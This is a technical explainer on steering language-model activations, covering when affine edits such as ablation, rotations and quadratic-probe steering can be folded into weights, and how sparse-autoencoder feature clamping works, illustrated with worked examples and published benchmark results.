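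(I − rrᵀ)h / RMS((I − rrᵀ)h)

but replacing W by W(I − rrᵀ) gives it the equivalent of

(I − rrᵀ)h / RMS(h)

The result has the right direction but the wrong length. Ablation shortens (5, 5) by a factor of about 7 and (5, 0) by a factor of 1.25, so the reading matrix would need a different correction for each token, but a fixed matrix applies the same correction to all of them. The altered reading matrices would also discard anything later layers write along r, whereas a single ablation leaves those later writes in place.

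The proof also fails, at a different step, if each layer's edit removes a different direction. Suppose the first edit removes the direction (1, 0) and leaves (0, 5) in the stream. That vector has a projection of 4 onto (0.6, 0.8), so an edit that removes (0.6, 0.8) after the next write has to change the old value as well as the new contribution. Directions can differ between layers if the edit acts on the normalised copy that each layer reads, because each layer's reading matrices can then include that layer's M and c. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to those copies in their part-of-speech experiment, so their edits could be folded into the weights even though each layer had a different edit.

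An edit limited to certain token positions generally can't be folded into the weights either. The embedding is a partial exception in GPT-2, which stores a separate vector for each position. A constant shift at the third token, applied before the first block, can be added to the third positional vector. GPT-2 has no position-specific parameters after that point, so later edits can't be folded in this way.

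Some architectures prevent folding even when one direction is ablated everywhere. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 as models that apply RMSNorm to a layer's output before adding it to the stream. Write u for the output of the writing matrix and γ for the gains of this extra norm. The stream receives γ ⊙ u / RMS(u), and the component of that along r is

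(γ ⊙ r)·u / RMS(u)

Projecting r out of the writing matrix makes r·u zero, but the layer's output can still have a component along r because the gains rescale each coordinate of u separately. For example, r = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0.8, −0.6) are orthogonal, but gains of 1 and 2 turn u into (0.8, −1.2) before the division by RMS(u), and that vector has a component of −0.48 along r. In general, this component vanishes only when all the gains are equal. A different projection could keep r out of the stream, but it would also change RMS(u), so the layer's output would still differ from what ablation gives.

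In models with an extra norm after the writing matrix, the existing parameters can't add even a constant vector v exactly, because the norm would rescale the matrix's bias differently for each token. An exact shift requires a new parameter, an offset after the norm, like the one the older LayerNorm already has.

### Rotating the stream

A rotation at a single site also changes the value carried by the skip connection, and yet it folds exactly. Let u and v now be two perpendicular vectors of length 1. A fixed-offset rotation turns every activation by the same angle θ in the plane they span:

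Q = I + (cos θ − 1)(uuᵀ + vvᵀ) + sin θ (vuᵀ − uvᵀ)

The matrix Q is orthogonal, meaning that QᵀQ = I, so it leaves lengths unchanged and Qᵀ undoes it. (An edit that turns each activation by whatever angle brings it to a chosen position is non-affine, and a later section covers it.)

The norm is what makes the difference. Since Qh has the same length as h, it has the same root mean square, and without gains

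RMSNorm(Qh) = Qh / RMS(h) = Q·RMSNorm(h)

Rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating, unless the norm has gains, which scale each entry by its own factor. An engineer can remove the gains by merging them into the next matrix that reads the norm's output, replacing W with W·diag(g) and setting the gains to 1.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used this property to shrink language models. They prove that multiplying every writer by one orthogonal matrix and every reader by its inverse, from the embedding to the output matrix, leaves the model's output unchanged. They then rotate the stream so that the directions with little variation line up with particular entries, and delete those entries. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to store and run models in 4-bit arithmetic.

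For steering, the aim is to change the output, so the rotation must not cancel everywhere. The trick is to leave the stream unrotated at the site and alter everything after it:

1. Each later reading matrix W becomes WQ, and so does the output matrix.
2. Each later writing matrix W becomes QᵀW, and its bias b becomes Qᵀb.

To see that this matches the edit, let s be the stream in the altered model and suppose the stream in the steered model is Qs, as it is immediately after the site. A reader in the altered model computes WQ·RMSNorm(s), which equals the steered model's W·RMSNorm(Qs), so the layer produces the same t in both. The steered stream becomes Qs + Wt and the altered stream becomes s + QᵀWt, so the steered stream is still Q times the altered one. This remains true after every later layer, and the altered output matrix applies Q at the end, so both models produce the same output.

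Suppose Q is a quarter turn, which takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3). If the next layer adds (1, 0), the steered stream becomes (−3, 3). In the altered model, the stream stays at (3, 4) and the next layer adds (0, −1), which gives (3, 3). Applying Q to (3, 3) gives (−3, 3), the same as the steered stream.

Q − I involves only u and v, so its rank is at most two. Each altered matrix therefore differs from the original by a matrix of rank at most two, which can be stored as a rank-two LoRA adapter. Merging the norm's gains g into W first would change the stored matrix by far more than rank two. Leaving the gains in the norm and replacing W by W·diag(g)·Q·diag(g)⁻¹ gives the same output with a change of rank at most two, as long as no gain is zero.

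Each change is small, but building a rotation into the weights halfway through a 32-block Llama model means changing 113 matrices: seven in each of the 16 later blocks, plus the output matrix. An activation edit needs only one extra step at one place in the model.

Two other edits fold along with rotation. A constant c added after the rotation goes into the last bias before the site as Qᵀc. Multiplying the whole stream by a positive number α also folds, apart from the effect of the tiny ε in the norm. The norm removes the stream's overall scale before later layers read it, so dividing every later writing matrix and its bias by α gives the same proportions as the edit. Any edit of the form αQh + c therefore folds at a single site. This approach works only for edits of that form, because the edit's matrix must multiply every vector's length by the same factor, and only a scaled orthogonal matrix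 does that. *DOTResize* (2025), another method for shrinking models, faces the same limit. It uses general invertible matrices, which can change lengths, so it has to split each one into an orthogonal factor and a remainder before applying it at the skip connections.

Giving each block its own rotation requires an extra matrix in the skip connection. For a steering edit, this matrix can be moved into the later weights, because the edit does not need each block to use its own coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues seem to contradict this when they write that the matrix cannot be computed in advance, but they needed separate coordinates for each block so that they could delete entries there.

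In practice, numerical precision limits how closely a weight edit matches the activation edit. Ashkboos and colleagues computed their rotations in double precision because single precision led to a different final accuracy.

Whether an edit can be built in exactly also depends on the architecture. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that LayerNorm treats the direction with all entries equal differently from other directions, because it subtracts the mean. Ashkboos and colleagues convert such models to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream. Rotating the converted stream matches the original steering edit if the entries of u and of v each sum to zero, since the rotation then leaves the mean unchanged. Otherwise, it is a slightly different edit. Models like Gemma 2 are harder because they apply the gains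 of an extra norm after the writing matrix and just before the addition. There is no later matrix to merge these gains into, and Qᵀ cannot pass through them unless they are equal. QuaRot therefore assumes that norms come only before each layer.

### Steering along a quadratic probe

Zhu and Khalili's method, WAQS, shows how far an affine edit can adapt to its input. It moves each activation along the gradient of a quadratic probe, which gives the affine edit T(h) = (I + 2αP)h + αp. A smooth probe more complicated than a quadratic would not give an affine edit. Common refinements also make the edit non-affine. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length requires dividing by a norm, and stopping once the score is high enough adds a threshold.

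The restriction to quadratic probes applies only to edits that are gradient steps. Other affine edits, such as rotations and LEACE, can also be folded into the weights. Their matrices are generally not symmetric, while the matrix 2P from a quadratic probe always is, so these edits are generally not the gradient step of any probe.

Zhu and Khalili explain the method with a statistical model in which activations with the concept follow a normal distribution with mean μ₊ and covariance Σ₊, and those without it follow one with μ₋ and Σ₋. The best possible probe is then quadratic, and its gradient is

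Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − h) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − h)

This pulls h towards the centre of the positive class and pushes it away from the centre of the negative class. If the covariances are equal, the terms in h cancel and leave a constant shift. If both covariances are the identity, that shift is the difference of means. The quadratic part therefore matters only when the classes differ in how much they spread or in which directions.

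They present the curved edit as one that bends activations towards the positive cluster, but a one-dimensional case shows that it can do the opposite. In the previous section's example, gloomy texts had projections with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and cheerful texts had mean 9 and standard deviation 2. The gradient is

(9 − h)/4 − (5 − h) = 0.75h − 2.75

The gradient is 1 at the gloomy mean and 4 at the cheerful mean, so the edit pushes hardest on texts that are already cheerful. When the activation is below about 3.67, the gradient is negative, and the edit makes the gloomiest texts gloomier. The probe is still right, because an activation far from both means, on either side, is more likely to come from the class with the larger standard deviation. But raising the probe's score doesn't always make the text more cheerful. If the standard deviations are swapped, the gradient is 7.75 −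 0.75h, and the edit moves activations towards 10.3 from both sides.

For a stream of 4,096 entries, the matrix P would have nearly 17 million entries, so Zhu and Khalili restrict it to low rank. At rank one, the quadratic part of the score is the product of two projections, (u·h)(v·h), and the whole probe has 12,289 parameters.

Their truthfulness tests used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained the probes on the output of a single attention head at the last token of the prompt. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The two percentages are multiplied, so a model that is truthful only because it avoids answering scores lower. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the one true answer a higher probability than any false one. Cross-entropy measures fluency on other text, and lower is better. The ±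 figures give the spread over five random seeds.

| Model | Edit | True (%) | True × informative (%) | MC1 (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Quadratic probe | 41.6 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 0.6 | 35.4 ± 1.8 | 2.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | Linear probe | 38.1 ± 0.6 | 13.3 ± 0.3 | 33.8 ± 1.3 | 2.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | Difference of means | 39.5 ± 0.4 | 18.8 ± 0.3 | 33.8 ± 1.3 | 2.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Quadratic probe | 42.2 ± 2.2 | 20.7 ± 1.4 | 51.4 ± 5.3 | 2.97 |
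| Gemma-3-12B | Linear probe | 36.7 ± 2.0 | 16.0 ± 1.3 | 48.8 ± 1.6 | 2.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Difference of means | 37.2 ± 1.9 | 16.4 ± 1.0 | 50.7 ± 2.9 | 3.03 |

The quadratic edit scores best on every truthfulness measure in the table. Its lead is larger than the spread between seeds on the two judged measures, but not clearly so on MC1. On Llama, its cross-entropy was noticeably worse, 2.41 against 2.13 and 2.17, though Zhu and Khalili call these comparable. They give no scores for the unsteered models in this comparison, so we can't tell from it how much any of the edits helped.

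To test whether the quadratic edit's gain came from adapting to the input, they replaced it with a frozen version that adds the same vector to every activation, the average of those the full edit would have added over the training examples. On Llama, this lowered the product of truth and informativeness from 20.4% to 13.5%, about the level of the linear probe, so adaptation accounts for nearly all of the quadratic probe's advantage over the linear one. However, adding a different constant vector, the difference of means, reached 18.8%, only 1.6 points below the full quadratic edit.

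Folding is exact at the site of these tests because the attention output matrix multiplies the head's output directly. The folded edit acts at every token, although the probe used only the last token of each prompt. In a separate experiment, Zhu and Khalili steered at seven positions within a block and concluded that folding works at all of them, including the residual stream. The table gives their MC1 scores and the weights each edit could be folded into in a model that normalises only the inputs of its layers.

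| Position | MC1 | Weights that could hold the edit exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before attention | 0.300 | none |
| Normalised input to attention | 0.267 | query, key and value matrices |
| Attention output | 0.267 | attention output matrix |
| Stream between attention and MLP | 0.283 | none |
| Normalised input to the MLP | 0.283 | the MLP's input matrix or matrices |
| MLP output | 0.267 | MLP output matrix |
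| Stream after the MLP | 0.283 | none |

The scores show that steering has an effect at these positions, but not whether the edit can be folded into the weights. Zhu and Khalili acknowledge, in discussing the method's limits, that an edit to the stream generally has to run during inference because of the skip path. They are right, since I + 2αP is almost never a scaled rotation. The scores are also weak evidence about which position is best, because they correspond to 16, 17 and 18 correct answers out of 60.

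Folding an edit into the weights saves little time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the folded edit generated 2,636.7 tokens per second, the same as the unedited model, while adding a constant vector at run time gave 2,629.1, a loss of 0.3%. A quadratic edit at run time would be slower than adding a constant vector, but at low rank it needs only a few dot products per token. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to fold than the fact that folding produces an ordinary model file.

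### LoReFT, an affine edit learned by training

*ReFT* (2024) trains activation edits as an alternative to LoRA, keeping the model's weights frozen. Its main version, LoReFT, has the form

T(h) = h − RRᵀh + R(Bh + b)

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, usually only a few, and training chooses R, the matrix B and the vector b. The first two terms ablate those directions, and the last writes new values along them, computed from the activation itself. With B = 0 the edit fixes each projection at a constant. Zhu and Khalili describe ReFT as learning an "input-independent" intervention, but only its parameters are fixed. The change it makes varies with h, and the edit is affine, like theirs.

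LoReFT's edit is affine, but it can't be folded into the weights because of where it acts. It edits the residual stream at chosen layers, and only at the first few and last few tokens of the prompt, whereas a weight change would act on every token, including those the model generates. The edit affects later tokens indirectly, through attention to the edited ones. Because the number of edited tokens is fixed, the extra computation is the same for long and short prompts. *ReFT* also tests a simpler version, DiReFT, which drops the ablation term and the requirement that the directions be perpendicular, and describes it as LoRA applied directly to activations.

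On eight commonsense reasoning tasks with Llama-3 8B, LoReFT averaged 86.6% and DiReFT 85.4%, against 80.8% for LoRA, whose score came from an earlier paper. LoReFT trained parameters equal to 0.026% of the model's total, and LoRA 0.70%. On arithmetic problems, where the model has to write out its reasoning, LoReFT did worse than LoRA, averaging 42.6% against 46.9% with LLaMA-7B. *ReFT* suggests that an edit to the prompt loses influence as the answer grows longer. If so, restricting the edit to prompt tokens would save computation but lower accuracy on long answers. *ReFT* does not test the same edit at every token, so this explanation remains a guess. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats LoReFT with four directions as a competitive baseline for steering.

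An engineer could fold the same formula into the output matrix and bias of an attention or MLP layer if it were trained on that layer's output, before the addition to the residual stream, and applied at every token. The change to the matrix would have rank no greater than the number of directions.

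## Clamping sparse-autoencoder features

The directions in the last two sections came from labelled texts or from training on a task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands or millions of directions in a model's activations without labels. For each direction, it computes a number for how strongly that direction is present in a given activation. Feature clamping replaces one of these numbers with a chosen value and passes the result back to the model.

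### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that converts an activation into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then approximately reconstructs the activation from the list. Each number is the value of one feature. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which its value is highest, so they might label a feature "positive sentiment" if it has high values on texts praising films.

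Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, has a vector wᵢ and a bias bᵢ for each feature i, and computes

zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(zᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here zᵢ is the feature's pre-activation and fᵢ(h) its value, and a feature is "on", or fires, when its value is above zero. The second half, the decoder, has a direction dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

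ĥ = b_dec + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

The rebuilt vector ĥ is never quite right. What it misses, e(h) = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error.

Training minimises the squared length of the error plus a penalty on the feature values, and the penalty pushes most of these values to zero. Templeton and colleagues multiply each value by the length of its decoder vector before applying the penalty. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the decoder vectors. The feature values they report also include this length, so we can take each dᵢ to have length 1 from here on.

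The largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Other SAEs replace the ReLU, and *LangFIR* (2026) gives the two common replacements. JumpReLU keeps z unchanged if z is above a learned threshold θ and returns zero otherwise. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest values in the list and sets the others to zero.

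### The clamping formula

Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature to a value c in four steps:

1. Encode the activation h to get the value of every feature.
2. Decode the list to get ĥ, and subtract ĥ from h to get the error e(h).
3. Replace the chosen feature's value f(h) with c, and leave the other values as they were.
4. Decode the altered list, add e(h) back, and send the result on to the next layer.

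The decoder is a weighted sum, so changing one weight from f(h) to c changes the sum by (c − f(h))d, where d is the chosen feature's decoder direction. Step 4 therefore gives ĥ + (c − f(h))d + e(h). Since ĥ and e(h) add up to h,

T(h) = h + (c − f(h))d

The other features and the error cancel out. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, the edit needs only one encoder vector, one bias and one decoder direction, even if the SAE has millions of features. The value c can be negative, although the encoder never produces a negative value.

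A different edit results if step 4 leaves out the error and the altered reconstruction takes the place of h:

T(h) = h − e(h) + (c − f(h))d

This edit changes the activation even when c equals f(h), because it also deletes everything that the SAE failed to capture. If the SAE explains 65% of the variance, the edit removes the other 35% at every token, even where the text is unrelated to the feature. It also confines the activation to a small part of the space. As long as the same features stay on, ĥ is an affine function of h whose matrix is the sum of dᵢwᵢᵀ over those features, so the matrix's rank can't exceed the number of features. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a top-k SAE that keeps 32 features on for activations with 3,072 entries, but they avoided this restriction by adding the error back.

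Keeping the error is a drawback when the aim is to remove a concept. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that the edit leaves anything the SAE hasn't captured unchanged. If part of the sentiment in an activation is in e(h), clamping the sentiment feature to zero doesn't remove that part.

### Two affine pieces

With a ReLU encoder, the clamp is one of two affine maps, depending on the sign of z = w·h + b:

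- If z is zero or negative, the feature is off, f(h) = 0, and T(h) = h + cd. This is a constant shift.
- If z is positive, the feature is on, f(h) = w·h + b, and T(h) = (I − dwᵀ)h + (c − b)d. The matrix differs from the identity by dwᵀ, which has rank one.

Directional ablation has a similar matrix, I − rrᵀ, but it uses the same vector r to measure the component and to subtract it, whereas a clamp measures with w and subtracts along d. The clamp is continuous at the boundary z = 0, where both pieces give h + cd. It is still not affine, because its matrix is I on one side of the boundary and I − dwᵀ on the other.

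Suppose a sentiment feature has w = (1, 0), b = 0 and d = (0.8, 0.6), and the clamp sets it to 3. The activation (5, 5) has a value of 5, so the edit adds −2d and gives (3.4, 3.8). The activation (−1, 5) has a value of 0, so the edit adds 3d and gives (1.4, 6.8). The average of the two results is (2.4, 5.3). But the midpoint of the two activations is (2, 5), with a value of 2, and the edit sends it to (2.8, 5.6). The clamp fails the midpoint test, so nobody can fold it exactly into a neighbouring linear layer. (A later section shows how to write it as an extra hidden unit.)

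With JumpReLU, the size of the change from clamping drops by θ as z crosses the threshold. If θ = 1, a token with z = 0.99 has a feature value of 0, and a token with z = 1.01 has a value of 1.01. Clamping the feature to 3 therefore moves these nearly identical activations by 3 and 1.99. With ReLU, the same clamp would move them by 2.01 and 1.99.

With a top-k rule, the change also depends on features other than the one being clamped. Suppose k = 2 and the three largest pre-activations are 6 for a holiday feature, 4 for sentiment and 3 for past tense. Sentiment is in the top two, so clamping it to 5 adds d. At another token, the past-tense feature is at 4.5 and the others are unchanged. Sentiment is no longer in the top two, so its value becomes 0 and the same clamp adds 5d. The edit is five times as large even though the sentiment pre-activation is still 4.

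### What the encoder finds after a clamp

A clamp sets the feature's value in the list, but it doesn't guarantee that the edited activation has that value. If the same encoder processed T(h), the new pre-activation would be

w·T(h) + b = z + (c − f(h))(w·d)

For a feature that was on, z and f(h) are equal, so the result is c only if w·d = 1 or the clamp had nothing to change. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so w·d can differ from 1, and in the example above it is 0.8. Clamping the feature from 5 to 0 at (5, 5) subtracts 5d = (4, 3) and leaves (1, 2). The encoder gives the feature a value of 1 there, because the edit lowered it by only 0.8·5 = 4. Clamping again would lower it to 0.2. Directional ablation needs to be applied only once, since r·r = 1.

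Clamping can also miss the target when the feature was off, because the ReLU replaces a negative pre-activation with 0. For example, the activation (−1, 5) has a pre-activation of −1, but a clamp to 3 calculates the change from 0. The result re-encodes to −1 + 3·0.8 = 1.4.

Dividing by w·d corrects the mismatch. The edit

T(h) = h + d·(c − w·h − b) / (w·d)

gives every activation a pre-activation of exactly c, and it sends (5, 5) to (0, 1.25) when c = 0. It is also affine, because it uses the pre-activation directly and has no ReLU. In the terms of the earlier section on ablation, it fixes a projection obliquely. However, with c = 0 it also raises every negative pre-activation to zero, so it changes all the texts on which the feature was off, and those are the texts that a clamp to zero leaves alone.

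Step 3 leaves the other features' values in the list unchanged, but adding a multiple of d to the activation changes the pre-activation of feature j by (c − f(h))(wⱼ·d). For example, if wⱼ·d is 0.3 for the holiday feature, lowering the sentiment feature by 5 also lowers the holiday feature's pre-activation by 1.5.

The later layers of the model don't use the SAE's encoder, so a re-encoded value is only a diagnostic, and it can mislead. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1.5, the leftover 1 in the example would be re-encoded as 0, although the activation still has a positive component along w. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more drastic mismatch in models whose true features are known, where a feature's decoder direction can be correct even though its encoder never fires when the concept is present. Clamping such a feature to zero would do nothing, but clamping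 it to a high value would still add the right direction.

### Clamping, multiplying or adding

Researchers can also multiply a feature's value by a factor, clamp it only at tokens where the feature is active, or add the feature's decoder direction regardless of its value. The table shows how far each edit moves an activation along d when the feature's value is 0, 2 or 5.

| Edit | Change to h | f = 0 | f = 2 | f = 5 |
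|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3d | 3d | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Clamp to 3 at every token | (3 − f)d | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| Clamp to 3 where the feature is on | (3 − f)d if f > 0, otherwise none | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Double the value | f·d | 0 | +2 | +5 |

Only the addition is affine. Doubling the value strengthens a concept that is already there but can't introduce it into other text, and neither can clamping only where the feature is on. This conditional clamp also has a jump, even with a ReLU encoder, because the change is close to 3d when the value is just above zero and is zero when the value is zero. When the target or the multiplier is zero, the last three edits all subtract f(h)d.

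Clamping the feature to 3 at every token raises sentiment in neutral texts but lowers it in very cheerful ones. To avoid this reversal, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added features' decoder directions instead. The study tested 300 features in each of four small or mid-sized models, whose SAEs included ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k types. Statistics computed before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, predicted which features would have consistent effects and few side effects. The most useful statistic differed from model to model, and the predictions were weakest for Gemma-2-2B.

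*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared clamping with addition on 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one very poor rating lowers it sharply. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

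| Edit | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the decoder direction | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Clamp | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |
| Clamp, but only upwards | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

All three did badly. Adding the difference of class means scored 0.239 on the same test. Clamping did worse than addition at every layer, though the gap was smaller in the larger model. The upward-only clamp, which is similar to the capping in the next section, never lowers a feature, and it did no better than the ordinary clamp. So the reversal that Duan wanted to avoid is probably not why clamping did badly here.

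It isn't clear what caused the gap. A sparse feature is off at most tokens, where a clamp and an addition of the same size make the same change. Once the steered model begins to write about the concept, the feature turns on and the clamp adds less than the addition would, which may explain some of the gap. Wu and colleagues' printed formula may explain more of it. The formula has no ReLU, threshold or bias, so it subtracts w·h even where that is negative. If their code follows the formula, they tested an affine edit that changes most tokens by varying amounts, and their scores are weak evidence about the clamp that Templeton and colleagues used.

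### Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

Templeton and colleagues clamped features on every input and at every token position. They measured c in units of the feature's maximum over the SAE's training data, so c = 10 means ten times that maximum. Clamping a Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a transport infrastructure feature to 5 made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

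Templeton and colleagues' most informative demonstrations used a feature that activates on errors in computer code. Clamping it to a large positive value on correct code made the model predict an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output that the code would have produced without the fault. With one extra symbol in the prompt, marking the start of a new line, the model rewrote the code correctly, although Templeton and colleagues warn that this result depended on the details of the prompt. The experiments are evidence that the feature affects how the model handles errors. Observing where the feature activates could not show this, because a feature could activate reliably on errors without affecting the output.

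Values between −10 and 10 were usually enough, and at around ±100 the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp a feature outside its natural range. They suspect this is because related features usually activate together and a clamp changes only one of them.

Clamping to such large values is almost the same as adding a constant vector. In the units used here, f(h) lies between 0 and 1 on ordinary text, so clamping to c = 10 adds between 9d and 10d. Adding 9.5d to every activation would match that change to within about 5%. The well-known results on Claude 3 Sonnet therefore depend little on the part of the clamp that varies with the current activation.

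These were single demonstrations. Templeton and colleagues also compared clamping with adding a difference-of-means vector computed from a few example texts. The two methods worked about equally well on two of seven concepts, and only clamping was useful on the other five. But the team had picked the seven concepts because clamping worked on them, and they tuned the strengths by hand.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering 29 features related to social bias and political views in the same model. The post describes the edit as adding a constant along the feature's direction but refers to the earlier paper for details. At large values, this edit is nearly the same as clamping. Across all the features, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed fairly steady for steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell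 sharply outside that range.

Within that range, steering had measurable but sometimes unexpected effects. Turning a "multiple perspectives" feature up to 5 lowered a standard measure of social bias by about 3% overall, and its age-bias component by 17%. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised gender bias by 10% as the factor went from −5 to 5, and also raised age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the model's answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature specifically about immigration. Anthropic concludes that the texts that activate a feature do not reliably predict the effects of steering it. Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, so small differences may be noise.

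### Negative values and conditional clamps

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models worse at a set of biology questions without harming their other knowledge. They clamped each feature only at tokens where it was active, so that the models would process unrelated text as before. To avoid counting lucky guesses, they tested only questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options.

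One case study followed a single feature for evolution and adaptation in gemma-2b-it, on one question:

| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change; the right answer keeps a probability above 0.99 |
| 0 to −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | Probability moves from the right answer to one wrong answer |
| about −18 to −20 | The wrong answer has a probability above 0.99 |

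Accuracy on unrelated exam questions didn't fall until the clamp went past −30. The feature's highest value was 10.88 on the biology questions and 2.6 on a sample of web text, so a clamp of −20 is about two to eight times as far from zero as those maximums. After the edit, the model got 19 of the 24 orderings wrong, compared with about 18 expected from random guessing.

Clamping to zero takes away only the part of the activation that the SAE assigns to this feature. The reconstruction error, other features on the same topic, and whatever a mismatch between w and d leaves behind all remain. Goodfire's experience with Llama-3-8B points the same way. Its SAE often had several features that came on for similar inputs. Setting one of them high was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often required negative values for more than one. Goodfire suggests that later layers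 may restore a feature that an edit has removed. (The company retired its public demo in February 2026.)

Clamping a feature to a large negative value such as −20 removes information, but it also adds a vector that the model never meets in ordinary use, because no text gives the feature a negative value. Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction of that vector mattered. They kept the original features as detectors, but clamped randomly chosen features to a large negative value whenever the detectors fired. This worked much less well than the original edit in gemma-2-2b-it, but just as well in gemma-2b-it. The second result suggests that the SAE mainly served to recognise the topic in gemma-2b-it, and that almost any large disturbance would have spoiled the answers.

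Clamping 10 to 50 features at once in gemma-2-2b-it lowered accuracy on biology as much as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on chosen topics. Clamping hurt performance on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but hurt prediction of web text less. Farrell and colleagues note that clamping also leaves the knowledge in the weights.

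Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, looked for a more selective condition. One of their edits clamps five topic features, but only when they exceed a small threshold above zero. The other watches ten topic features, and if any of them exceeds 0.05, it clamps a different feature k:

T(h) = h + (c − fₖ(h))dₖ if some watched feature exceeds 0.05, and T(h) = h otherwise

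In its post, Anthropic had listed this kind of edit, which changes one feature only when another is active, among the ideas it had not tried. Khoriaty and colleagues tested both on gemma-2-2b. The combined score in the table multiplies the share of above-chance accuracy (chance is 25%) that the model kept on other subjects by the share that it lost on biology.

| Method | Biology | Other subjects | Combined score |
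|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp five topic features to −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Watch ten features, clamp another to −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Khoriaty and colleagues conclude that conditional clamping can compete with RMU, but the combined scores are very close, and each is the best from a search over settings. Both clamps also did some harm to the other subjects, while RMU did none. When the researchers tried to recover the biology answers with adversarial prompts, both the clamped model and the RMU model produced gibberish. That is a form of resistance, but it is also consistent with a clamp of −500 breaking the model's output whenever the topic comes up. Neither an accuracy close to 25% nor the combined score can distinguish lost knowledge from broken output.

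### Side effects on unrelated tasks

O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature upwards at every token to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe requests. They chose the feature by testing candidates that were active when the model refused one unsafe request. Because they kept the reconstruction error, running the SAE without a clamp would leave the model unchanged, so the unedited model is a fair baseline. The GSM8K benchmark in the table consists of school-level arithmetic problems.

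| Clamped value | Unsafe requests declined | Safe requests declined | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 halved the arithmetic score. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was attempting the questions and getting them wrong. On MMLU, it also began choosing option C far more often than the other options. A safety system prompt, the usual alternative to clamping, raised the refusal rate on unsafe requests to only 69.5% but left the MMLU score at 68.0%.

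The losses don't come from the feature's subject. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead, the model brought up philosophy in unrelated answers, and its benchmark scores could fall even further. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with MMLU falling from 68.0% to 59.1% under a moderate clamp. Their SAE had only 24,576 features, and they suggest that a larger one might have narrower features with fewer side effects. They also suggest steering only the prompts that a separate classifier flags, which would leave other prompts unaffected.

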